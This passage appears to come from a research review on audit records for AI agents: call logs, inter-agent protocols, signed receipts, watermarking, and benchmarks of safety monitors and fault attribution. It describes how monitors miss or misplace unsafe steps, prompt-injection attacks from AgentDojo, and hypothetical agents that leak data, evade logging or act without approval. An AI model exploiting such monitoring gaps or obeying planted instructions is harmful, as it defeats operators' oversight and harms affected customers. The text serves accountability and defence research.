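The competing records were fairly weak, too. The comparison didn't include a log with the full text of every model call and separate entries for approvals. Such a log would have shown an auditor when an instruction was no longer in the model's input. According to TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry's conventions now also cover memory operations. Shah and Kathrotia say that work in production still needs testing.

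The studies of compaction, memory and rollback are better evidence for recording transfers. Three other research groups conducted them without using this record format, and each found failures whose cause a log of tool calls would have left out.

### What an operator can't record

Writing these records requires control of the harness. A company that runs its own can wrap each transfer in a small piece of code, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals. In their tests, the wrappers took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes. Those times exclude checks by a model. Wang and colleagues' extractor took 0.03 to 12.93 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens, depending on how many user messages it had to read.

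A company that buys a finished agent may be unable to add the wrappers. Even a company with its own harness may let its model provider handle some transfers. Anthropic, for example, describes its compaction feature as a replacement for compaction in the customer's software. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* documented in May 2026, the customer gets back a readable summary, so the harness can still record the input and the output. The default summary prompt lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but doesn't mention the user's limits. Developers can replace the prompt, or pause after the summary to add anything missing.

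OpenAI returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The customer can save the history beforehand but can't read the item to see what it kept. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while the agent's messages, tool calls and results go into the encrypted item. The refund user's instruction would therefore remain readable, but nobody could check whether the model still had the reason for the refused draft.

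Server caches present a similar problem. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia would have the harness log that fact and, after a rollback, resend the whole prompt without relying on saved server state. An auditor would know the company took this precaution but couldn't inspect the cache.

An attacker may also steer the agent onto a channel that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open, and they assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator can't rewrite the store. Those assumptions suit a company investigating its own agent's mistakes, but an outsider who suspects the company would want evidence written by someone else.

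## When the counterpart is another agent

Evidence recorded outside the company matters even more when the refund agent deals with an agent that someone else runs. The agents act for different principals, each organisation keeps its own log, and no operator controls both agents. The agents can also negotiate, so a dispute may be about what they agreed, and a call log has no entry for an agreement.

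Suppose the company's agent in the refund example then asks its payment provider's agent to pay the late refund the same day. The provider's agent offers to do so for a $15 fee, then raises the fee to $25. The company's agent sends "Agreed" before the $25 offer reaches it.

| Company's log | Provider's log |
|---|---|
| Received an offer: $15 | Sent an offer: $15 |
| Sent "Agreed" | Sent a new offer: $25 |
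| Received a new offer: $25 | Received "Agreed" |

Both logs are accurate and complete, but someone reading only the company's log would conclude that the fee was $15, and someone reading only the provider's would conclude that it was $25. An auditor with both logs could work out that the messages crossed, but would still have to decide which offer "Agreed" referred to, because the message doesn't identify one.

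### Message, task, exchange or commitment

Two organisations that want matching records have to settle on a unit first.

| Unit | What one record covers | In the fee dispute | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One thing an agent sends | "Agreed" | Which message it answers |
| Task | A piece of work one agent does for another | The same-day payment | Terms the agents settled before the work began |
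| Exchange | A request or offer and the answer to it | The $15 offer and "Agreed" | Whether either agent had authority to agree |
| Commitment | An agreement that binds a principal, with its terms and the authority behind it | The payment and its fee, if the parties agreed on one | Offers that came to nothing |

As with calls and actions, the smaller unit is easier to log, but people argue about the larger one. Logging by exchange is a good compromise because an exchange is the smallest unit that includes both sides, but it works only if each answer identifies the request or offer it responds to.

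### How Agent2Agent groups messages and tasks

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is an open protocol for passing work from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the version completed in March 2026, which has four main objects. An agent card is a published description of an agent, its skills and its address. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a piece of work with a state and a history, and an artifact is something the task produced.

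Google Cloud's reference page *Task* calls the task A2A's "core unit of action". The agent doing the work generates the task's identifier, and the requesting agent receives it. Both agents can log it, so an auditor can match their logs without relying on timestamps. A wider context identifier groups several tasks and any separate messages, much as a conversation identifier does inside one company.

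A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the other agent needs more input or an authorisation. Once a task has ended, neither side can add messages to it, so a follow-up question starts a new task, usually in the same context. A message can list earlier tasks it refers to. An auditor investigating one refund may need every task in the context, not just the one that issued the refund.

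These identifiers help a lot, but A2A leaves several gaps for an auditor:

- An agent may answer a simple request with a single message and create no task. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, A2A has no operation for retrieving a message later. If the provider's agent quotes its $15 fee this way, the only copies are the ones each side saved.
- The agent doing the work sets the task's state. "Completed" is therefore that agent's claim about its own work.
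- By default, a call that sends a message waits until the task ends or pauses. A long task can outlast the network's time limit, so the call log may contain a time-out for work that later succeeded.
- The sample servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks in memory. A company that copied them without adding permanent storage would lose its tasks when the server restarted.

A2A also treats the other agent as opaque. The requesting company receives states and results but nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plans. That suits companies with secrets to protect, but the requesting company can't learn from A2A why the provider's agent raised its fee.

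None of the four objects is an offer or an acceptance. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, observe that using A2A doesn't settle the commercial terms, the agents' authority or how long anyone keeps the evidence. Companies have to settle those themselves.

### What a payment mandate records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers part of this gap for purchases. Its records, called mandates, are signed statements of what a principal has permitted an agent to buy. The version Google launched in September 2025 had three kinds:

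- An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy, within what limits and until when. It is for purchases the user won't be present to approve.
- A cart mandate contains the exact items and price. The merchant signs it to commit to the sale, and the user signs it to approve the purchase.
- A payment mandate goes to the payment network and the user's bank. It discloses that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

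If the provider and the company had both signed a cart with a $15 fee, neither could plausibly claim they had agreed on $25. An intent mandate would be weaker evidence, because if it allowed fees of up to $30, both prices would be within the agent's authority and the auditor would still need the acceptance.

A mandate also has to connect to the other evidence. Eberhardt and Habiba warn that a valid mandate doesn't by itself show that a later acceptance refers to the version of the offer the mandate covers, or that the seller had the goods or delivered them.

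### Receipts signed by the receiving side

In most designs so far, the agent's own side writes the log. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whoever receives the agent's call should write a signed receipt instead. The receiver could be a mail service, a database or another agent. Figuera's protocol, Sello, separates the agent's owner, who wants to check its work, from the operator whose computers it runs on. Sello works in six steps:

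1. The owner's public encryption key goes into the agent's authorisation token, a signed credential that the agent presents with each call.
2. The receiving service checks the token's signature and then performs or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, its result, the time, and SHA-256 digests of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so only someone with the owner's private key can read it.
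5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key. A short header stays readable and contains the signing key's identifier, a digest of the token and the address of a public log.
6. It sends the receipt to that log, which returns a proof that it has added the entry. Independent witnesses also sign the log's state, so its operator can't quietly rewrite it.

To check on the agent, the owner computes the token's digest and searches the log for every receipt with that digest. The owner then verifies each log proof and signature and decrypts the contents.

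Putting the encryption key inside the signed token stops a compromised agent from giving the service an attacker's key, which would leave the owner unable to read the receipts. When a signing key has been stolen, Sello relies on the log's clock rather than the service's, because the thief can write any date inside a receipt but can't change when the log accepted it.

The cryptography takes little time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt took 467 bytes. These times exclude sending the receipt over a network to a public log.

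If the mail service in the refund example had published receipts, the log would contain one for call 6 and another for call 7. The company could then have found the duplicate email without the lost confirmation.

One of Sello's rules could sometimes hide a duplicate request, though. To stop a service from passing off a copied receipt as a new event, the owner treats receipts as one event if they match in service key, token, action type, input and output digests, and time to the nearest second. Two real, identical requests in the same second would therefore count as one event if the service gave the same answer to both.

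### What a receipt can't prove

A receipt exists only if the agent contacts a service that issues receipts. If the log is empty, the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or worked through services outside the scheme. Figuera suggests that some services could send regular signals whether or not the agent called them, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. The protocol doesn't yet include this, and an operator might be able to block the signals.

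A service can also sign a false receipt, alone or together with the agent's operator. Figuera partly addresses this by comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. That wouldn't help with the fee, because only the provider received the message and could sign a receipt for an acceptance of $25 that the company's agent never sent. A receipt is therefore good evidence against the service that signed it but much weaker evidence against the other party. To bind the company, the provider needs a message the company signed.

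As with Sharif's call records, the text of an email the company has deleted can't be recovered from the digests. If the company has kept a copy, the receipt can prove the mail service received exactly that text.

Sello's first version doesn't guarantee that a log will return every matching receipt. A log that holds 20 could return ten, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, downloading the whole log and searching it, or publishing each receipt to several independent logs.

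Encryption also limits who can read the receipts. In the refund example, the company both owns and operates its agent, so the dental practice would depend on the company to decrypt them. Figuera sketches a version that a regulator could also read, but has not built it. If the owner loses the private key, nobody can read the old receipts.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests it might come from regulation, from customers who pay more for services that provide receipts, or from payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts. The payment route looks most promising because a seller already has to prove something to get paid, but it would not cover ordinary emails and database queries.

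### Two logs that check each other

Computer scientists had a design for two-sided records long before language models. In 2007 Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel described PeerReview, a system for computers that exchange messages without trusting one another. It works roughly like this:

1. Every computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed digest that commits it to its log up to and including that message.
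3. The receiver checks the digest, logs the message and returns a signed digest of its own log as an acknowledgement.
4. Other computers, acting as witnesses, collect these digests and request the logs behind them.
5. The witnesses rerun the log's inputs through a reference copy of the software and compare the outputs.

After step 3, each side has the other's signature on a log that contains the message. If one side later produces a log without it, the digests won't match, and anyone can verify the contradiction. If a computer doesn't respond to its witnesses, they treat it as suspect until it does.

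In the fee dispute, the company's "Agreed" would have come with a signed digest of a log that didn't yet include the $25 offer. That would prove the company had not acknowledged the higher price when it agreed. The offer might already have arrived, though, since a dishonest company could delay logging it.

Step 5 is difficult to apply to agents. PeerReview assumes that the same inputs produce the same outputs, but a language model may write something different on every run. An operator could log the model's replies as inputs and let witnesses rerun only the harness, which would reveal a skipped policy check but not whether the model behaved reasonably. The witnesses also have to read the logs, and competitors are unlikely to let each other do that.

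### Why a fair swap of receipts needs a third party

If a receipt mainly binds its signer, each side will want one from the other. But two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair swap without a third party they both trust. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a general version of this in 1999.

Suppose the company and the provider follow a protocol with a fixed series of messages. At the start neither has a valid receipt, and at the end both do. Each message gives new information only to the party that receives it, so one party must obtain a valid receipt before the other. That party can then stop responding and leave the other without one.

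Adding another acknowledgement only moves the problem to a later message. The parties can reduce the advantage by releasing their signatures in small pieces, but they can't eliminate it.

A third party both sides trust can solve the problem, and it doesn't have to handle every transaction. In designs that researchers call "optimistic", the parties first exchange signed promises and then the receipts. If one party stops halfway, the other takes the promise to the third party, which issues a valid substitute for the receipt. A marketplace or a payment network could do this for agents. Without such a third party, an audit record needs a way to mark an exchange as unacknowledged, and an auditor shouldn't treat a missing receipt as proof that the other side never got the message.

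### An airline and three hotels

Eberhardt and Habiba show what a record of a commitment could contain. In their invented example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight is disrupted, and its agent negotiates with three hotels. Hotel A offers 120 rooms at 640 UAE dirhams (AED) each, the airline proposes AED 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of AED 600.

A commitment takes three signed records:

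1. The offer fixes the parties, rooms, price, cancellation terms and deadline. Any change creates a new offer.
2. The acceptance points to the exact offer. Before the airline's software publishes it, the software checks the agent's authority and reserves the maximum cost, 120 × 600 = AED 72,000, from the airline's budget.
3. The confirmation points to the exact acceptance. Before the hotel's software publishes it, the software checks that the rooms are free and allocates them. If it can't, it issues a closure, which rules out any later confirmation of that offer.

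For version v of deal d, with offer o, acceptance a and confirmation c, Eberhardt and Habiba write:

Committed(d, v) ⇔ Valid(o, a, c) ∧ a.offer = (URI(o), CID(o)) ∧ c.accept = (URI(a), CID(a))

URI is a record's address, and CID is a digest of its content. "Valid" means that the signatures, parties, deal and version match and that the records include the required evidence of authority. The formula would settle the fee dispute, because the company's acceptance would contain the address and digest of the $15 offer. The provider would then have to confirm that offer or close it.

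Under this design, if the deadline passes without an answer, the airline keeps the AED 72,000 reserved, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet. Only a signed closure releases the money. This rule prevents the airline from spending the same money twice, but a lost connection could tie up its budget indefinitely.

The signatures don't prove that the rooms exist. A hotel controls its own software and could sign a confirmation without allocating any rooms. An auditor who suspects this needs to check the hotel's booking system as well.

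### What each hotel can see

The airline has a budget of AED 200,000, and its three bookings fit within it.

| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room (AED) | Amount reserved (AED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 600 | 72,000 |
| B | 100 | 580 | 58,000 |
| C | 80 | 650 | 52,000 |
| Total | 300 | | 182,000 |

The hotels mustn't see one another's offers or the airline's budget. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price. Each negotiation therefore gets a separate channel, and the airline keeps a private, signed record that links the three deals.

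As a result, Hotel A's auditor can see only Hotel A's exchange with the airline, which is what an ordinary two-party log would contain. Only someone inside the airline can reconstruct why the hotels received different prices. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that a shared record among competitors amounts to a set of two-party records for everyone except the buyer. Better technology wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from the parties' need for secrecy.

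Separate channels don't stop every leak. The airline based its counter-offer of AED 560 on Hotel B's offer of 580, so Hotel A can infer something about its competition from the number. A filter that checks whether the message contains only permitted fields would let the counter-offer through. The airline could use sealed bids with rules announced beforehand, or accept a limited leak, but the design includes neither option.

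The researchers set out to test whether a shared record helps people reconstruct decisions, but they measured no such benefit. Their prototype passes messages between agents, but they have only designed the software for checking authority, reserving money and controlling disclosure. They explored a simplified model of the rules in three configurations of 448 to 576 states and found no violations. When they removed the budget check, the model overspent. These results support the rules for reserving money and rooms, but those rules would work just as well with two ordinary logs.

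A shared record might still help an airline's finance team or auditor who joins after the planning agent has shut down. It might also help organisations that cooperate on a deal and have no reason to hide its terms, a situation the case doesn't cover.

### Joining the logs after something goes wrong

Organisations can also keep separate records and agree in advance on how to join them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes this for organisations whose agents work under common rules. Each organisation signs the part of the log that covers its own agents. A shared identity system links every agent to a principal, and tamper-evident storage lets each participant check that nobody else has altered the log.

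Here the acting side signs, whereas in Sello the receiving side does. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a signature proves only that the participant has committed itself to an account of the action, not that the action happened. An auditor can learn more by comparing the two kinds of record. If the provider's signed segment lists an acceptance of $25 and the company's lists $15, she at least knows that neither side can change its account later.

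In the airline's case, all three hotels would see one another's prices if they could read the joined log. The participants would therefore have to agree on who may join the segments and when. They might allow only an independent investigator to do so, and only after a complaint.

Reid and colleagues also want both agents to send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. In the fee dispute, one acknowledgement would contain $15 and the other $25, so the software could stop the deal. A shared vocabulary would help when two agents use a word such as "delivery" differently, and a cooling-off period would give people time to intervene.

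In another of Eberhardt and Habiba's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 a few days later, during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A log of the agent's permission and the final deal could look proper. To find the mistake, an auditor needs to know when the agent last checked its authority. Their design would record this because it checks again on acceptance.

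All of this requires the organisations to have agreed on common rules. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no shared identity system and nobody to settle disputes. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent keep a hash-chained trace signed with a protected key, so that it can prove its history to strangers without a shared ledger. The paper describes an architecture and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later work.

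### When the visible agent didn't start the task

The agent that signs a request may be working for another agent that doesn't appear in the log. In an example from Nian and colleagues, Agent B does a task for Agent A using a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log omits Agent A's part and the fact that the software chose the add-on during the run. Someone who read only that log would probably blame Agent B first.

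They propose measuring both the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility and how much of the chain is recorded on average. Suppose the full chain is user, Agent A, Agent B, add-on and service. If the log for every action contains only Agent B and the service, the share of complete chains is 0%, even though every call appears in the log. AEGIS, the program described earlier that checks tool calls before they run, has this limitation because it records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain above them.

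A chain may also be the wrong structure for the record. If three agents each contribute part of a faulty answer, an auditor needs a map of what each agent passed to the others.

The problem gets worse between organisations, because A2A hides what happens inside the other agent. If the provider's agent passes the refund to a subcontractor's agent, the company's log may contain only the provider's name. The provider's log contains the handover, but the subcontractor's log may list the provider as the customer and omit the company. An auditor would have to get all three logs and match the entries for each handover.

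The simplest remedy is for each handover to include the original principal, the task it belongs to and the permission it relies on. Eberhardt and Habiba add that an agent may pass on only permissions no broader than its own. Zou and colleagues build the same limit into signed credentials, so that a later mistake in an operator's settings can't widen what an agent may do. An auditor who has the whole chain can then check each step against the one before it and find where someone exceeded their authority.

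### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes the logs are gone and only the agents' text remains, perhaps because someone pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in the text as each agent writes it.

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a list of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that shifts those probabilities slightly, too little for a reader to notice. An auditor with a registry of the keys gives every token a score x for every agent. To smooth out chance, she averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

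f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w

A high value of f means that the text starting at position t matches agent a's key. Where the best-matching agent changes, the text has probably passed from one agent to another.

The method hides a mark for each agent in the text. With four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. The best comparison methods, which also hid marks, reached 74–84%, and two general-purpose language models working from the text alone reached at most 32%. The marks had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

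Finding the author of a passage is easier than finding the agent responsible for a failure. The researchers tested finding the responsible agent separately, using three search methods on records of failed multi-agent tasks.

| Record available | Agent at fault correctly named, with hidden marks | Without hidden marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transcript | 33–54% | 35–54% |
| Agents' identities removed | 21.5–24.5% | 0–4.2% |
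| Boundaries between turns corrupted | 35–37% | 25–34% |

The marks help when identities are missing, but the comparison favors them because the other methods have almost nothing to work with in a transcript without names. Even with the marks, the method identifies the wrong agent more than 75% of the time, which is worse than a random guess would be for a task with four agents. Without identities, it found the exact step that caused the failure in at most 15% of cases. These results might suggest where to look, but they are far too weak to justify blaming anyone.

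The method also needs cooperation in advance, because every agent has to add the mark while writing. The operator must therefore control how the model chooses its tokens. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the mark, and the researchers don't address deliberate removal or forgery. Forgery is a concern because the same key creates and detects the mark, so anyone with the registry could imitate any agent in it. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, since the key that checks it can't create it.

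The method also cannot recover who gave the orders. It shows the sequence in which different agents' passages appear in the final text, but an agent that only delegated the work may have left no text there.

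## How well each record reveals harm and locates the fault

When the dental practice complains about the refund email, the auditor already knows that something went wrong and has to find out where. Other harmful runs may never lead to a complaint, so somebody has to notice them first. A judge that is good at noticing harm may still be poor at naming the step or agent that caused it.

An auditor can judge single steps, sequences of steps or a whole run, whatever unit the record uses, as long as it keeps the separate steps and the links between them.

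### Noticing harm from part of a run

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of judging agents that operate a mobile phone. Its test set has 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe. Fifty-one of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones. This makes it harder for a judge to score well just by recognising risky kinds of task, which was possible in the SafetyDrift test. Each step includes a screenshot, the agent's action and a trace of changes in the phone's system. Human annotators marked the first unsafe step in each unsafe run.

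A model judging a single step saw only the current screen and action. To judge a whole run, the researchers either split it into stretches and called the run unsafe if the model flagged any of them, or showed the model a sample of steps spread evenly across the run. They also paired each model with automatic checks for changed system files and for sensitive text such as card numbers.

| Judge | Accuracy, by stretches | Accuracy, by sampled steps | Score for finding the first unsafe step |
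|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 56.9% | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o with automatic checks | 60.8% | 60.8% | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 61.1% | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with automatic checks | 71.7% | 69.1% | 31.4 |

The step score gives a judge full marks for picking the exact step and fewer marks the further its pick is from that step. This means it isn't an accuracy rate, so the last column can't be compared with the other two.

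Half the runs were unsafe, so random guessing would get about 50% of the verdicts right, and most of these judges did only a little better. Their accuracy was about the same on stretches as on samples. However, five of the six models judging alone had higher F1 scores on stretches. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe runs found. GPT-4o scored 56.0 on stretches and 40.5 on samples, perhaps because a sample can leave out the one step that matters.

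The automatic checks made a larger difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can change a settings file while the screen stays the same, so no judge could detect the change from screenshots alone. But the checks also search text that was already visible, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the extra data.

Judging every step separately can also produce many false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 38% of harmless 24-step runs (1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38). *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates for two monitors designed to assess completed runs. When one flagged step was enough to condemn a run, AgentDoG flagged 58.7% of the safe runs and ShieldAgent flagged 65.3%.

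A monitor's training matters too. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on completed runs and on single proposed actions with their history. One version of AgentDoG judged 74.1% of whole runs correctly but only 52.5% of steps. TS-Guard, which was built to check individual tool calls, got 71.5% of whole runs and 84.0% of steps right. The runs and steps came from different benchmarks, so either change could partly reflect difficulty, but a harder test wouldn't lower one monitor's score and raise the other's.

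### Knowing that a run is unsafe without knowing where

In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked judges for both a verdict on the whole run and a list of its risky steps. The runs involve no attacker, so the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact without confirming the recipient.

HINTBench has 596 runs averaging 24 steps. The main results cover 536 synthetic runs, 400 of them with planted failures. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, had a model turn them into safe runs, and then changed one to three points in a run to make it unsafe. A judge got credit for locating a risky step if the step it picked was within three steps of the right one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

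| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is safe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Locate the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Locate them and choose among five kinds of failure | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Locate them and choose among twelve kinds | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on whole-run verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the hardest task, though with only 37.9. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably help. The location test was lenient, since a random guess in a 24-step run would land within three steps of a given risky step about 27% of the time.

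The people did far better using the same runs, so the record contained evidence that the models failed to use. But these were fairly clear cases, because the researchers kept only runs that all three annotators accepted. The annotators disagreed about 331 of the 1,147 candidate runs (29%), and people would probably have struggled with those too.

The researchers also cut each unsafe run off right after its first risky action and mixed these with the openings of safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 80.3 to 64.4, and most models tended to call the shortened runs safe. This is partly because complete unsafe runs average 2.3 risky steps, so a judge gets more than one chance to notice a problem. Later steps in the record can also reveal the consequences of an earlier mistake.

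### Naming the step that caused the failure

The best-known test for locating faults is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. In the three original methods, a model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or used binary search to narrow down where the mistake was. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of these identified the step with the decisive mistake in only 14.2% of cases.

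Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tried the same methods with newer models and added a method of their own, which traces how information passed between steps. With the model GLM-5.2, the best way to read a log depended on what the auditor wanted to find.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
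| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Among the original methods, reading the whole log was best for finding the right agent and the approximate step, but worst for finding the exact step. The same was true with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Qwen3.8-Max, binary search was best on all three measures. DeFA found the exact step most often with every model, but its advantage is small if an answer within three steps is good enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single reading of the whole log did slightly better than DeFA on that measure (72.8% against 69.0%).

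An auditor who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore need only a model that reads the log once. How much a three-step margin matters also depends on the audit unit. In the refund example, three tool calls on either side of call 4 cover the entire run.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step because one agent may send many messages in a run. A judge can name the right agent but point to the wrong message from that agent.

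DeFA works in five stages:

1. It links steps that belong together by the rules of the system, such as a tool request and its result, or a delegated task and its execution.
2. A model adds links wherever a later step used something from an earlier one. If the run is long, the model reads one stretch in full alongside summaries of the rest.
3. The model lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
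4. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected the result.
5. It picks the decisive mistake by asking whether a correct alternative was possible at that point and would have turned failure into success.

In one example, an agent has to count the films that two top-ten lists have in common. Step 12 retrieves a table, step 16 compares the lists, and step 19 gives the answer as five when it should be six. The table includes *Demon Slayer*, but step 16 leaves it out. DeFA follows the links from step 12 to step 16 to step 19 and identifies step 16 as the source of the error, which matches the human label.

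In this method, a model has to infer which step used which information. Shah and Kathrotia point out that lineage fields would supply those links directly. A company that already records lineage could skip much of this inference but would still need a judge to decide which use of the information was a mistake.

DeFA did much better on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the exact step in 80.3% of cases. But the simple method of reading the whole log also improved, from 17.9% to 69.7%. Who&When Pro uses deliberately planted errors with known starting points, and its scoring accepts several answers for some runs. Both probably make the test easier. The difference between the benchmarks is a reason to be careful with any high score on planted faults, including those from the 240-run comparison of record formats.

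Other methods from 2026 did roughly as well as DeFA or worse. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents, but in only 29.1% of runs by hand-designed teams. Claude Sonnet 4, without a special method, found it in 38.8% and 18.9% respectively. DeFA's comparison didn't include the leading closed models of late 2026, which might score higher. For now, an auditor should treat the step such a method identifies as a lead to check, since even DeFA, at its best on Who&When, was wrong nearly half the time.

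TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a set of traces in which people marked the errors. Models that can read very long inputs did poorly at finding those errors, so fitting the whole record into a model's input isn't enough for it to find them reliably.

### Which step counts as the faulty one

All these scores assume that a run has a correct answer. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For the leak in the refund example, this definition would probably select the first draft, in call 3. If the agent had left the disputed order out of that draft, the policy check would not have refused it and the agent would not have written a second. But because the policy check stopped the first draft, that draft disclosed nothing. Most people would point to the second draft, which went to the customer.

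The duplicate email is a separate failure, which occurred because the agent made call 7 without first finding out what had happened to call 6. An auditor filling in a form with only one box for "the faulty step" would have to leave out either the leak or the duplicate.

Gu and colleagues mark three points in an unsafe run:

- The signal (s) is the first step at which someone could see the risk from what had happened so far.
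- The boundary (b) is the step that breaks the rule.
- The last preventable step (h) is the latest point at which stepping in would still prevent the harm.

The three steps always come in the order s ≤ b ≤ h, though two or all three may coincide. Suppose an agent finds salary records in a search result, copies them to a folder it isn't allowed to use, and later emails the folder to an outsider. The search result is the signal, the copying crosses the boundary, and the email is the last preventable step. In the refund example, the signal comes no later than the draft in call 3. Call 6, which delivered the first copy, is both the boundary crossing and the last preventable step.

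An engineer repairing the agent needs to know where the mistake began. A manager judging whether a supervisor should have stepped in needs to see the steps between the warning sign and the last chance to prevent harm. Both could use the same record, but they would reasonably locate the fault at different steps.

Monitors also differ in when they intervene. Gu and colleagues looked at when monitors first intervened in 1,260 unsafe runs. The larger version of their own monitor intervened before the last preventable step in 59.8% of runs, exactly at that step in 29.3%, and too late or never in 10.9%. Early alarms still count as catching the run, but an auditor who took the flagged step to be the moment of harm would often be wrong.

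Preparatory steps are especially hard to label. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an empty script. This is harmless by itself, but if a later step writes malicious code into the script, creating it was part of an attack. To train their detector, the researchers labelled the steps that directly carried out an attack as harmful and refusals as harmless, and left out the other steps of malicious tasks. In a separate test of early warning, they also labelled the step just before each attack as harmful. The detector was right about 97.3% of the time on average, but that figure covers only the clear-cut steps.

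Zheng and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases when they generated training runs for StepGuard, discarding any plan that didn't have exactly one unsafe step. This makes sense for training, because a model needs clear examples, but it means nobody knows how well these judges handle runs in which several small mistakes combine, or in which people could disagree about which mistake came first.

The record can make such disagreements worse. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) of code repairs that passed their tests but left the code vulnerable. The problem rarely began with the edit itself. Judges agreed more often on the kind of mistake than on the turn where it began, and they agreed least when the record contained only the final file.

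### Checking runs that have no approvals

Shah and Kathrotia also cite *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that existing traces lack necessary fields. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against fixed rules. Because no model judged the runs, the effect of the record is easier to see.

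They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for deletion is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the log", and ⧫ means "at some earlier point". The formula means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action, someone must have approved it beforehand.

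The main test used recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules' approval condition was never met and MonPoly flagged every action of a risky type. It flagged almost four in five benign banking runs, because moving money is often the agent's job there.

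The logs also lack timestamps, but that didn't cause these false alarms, because the five rules accept an approval from any earlier time. Timestamps matter for rules with a deadline. In logs that the researchers wrote themselves, one rule set a 24-hour limit on the age of a user's consent to a data export. MonPoly allowed the agent to export data when the consent was 12 hours old and flagged the same export when the consent was 48 hours old.

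Every AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never approves anything the agent proposes, and better logging would have had no approvals to record. The 29.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the false alarms a company would get if people approve its agents' actions and the software records those approvals.

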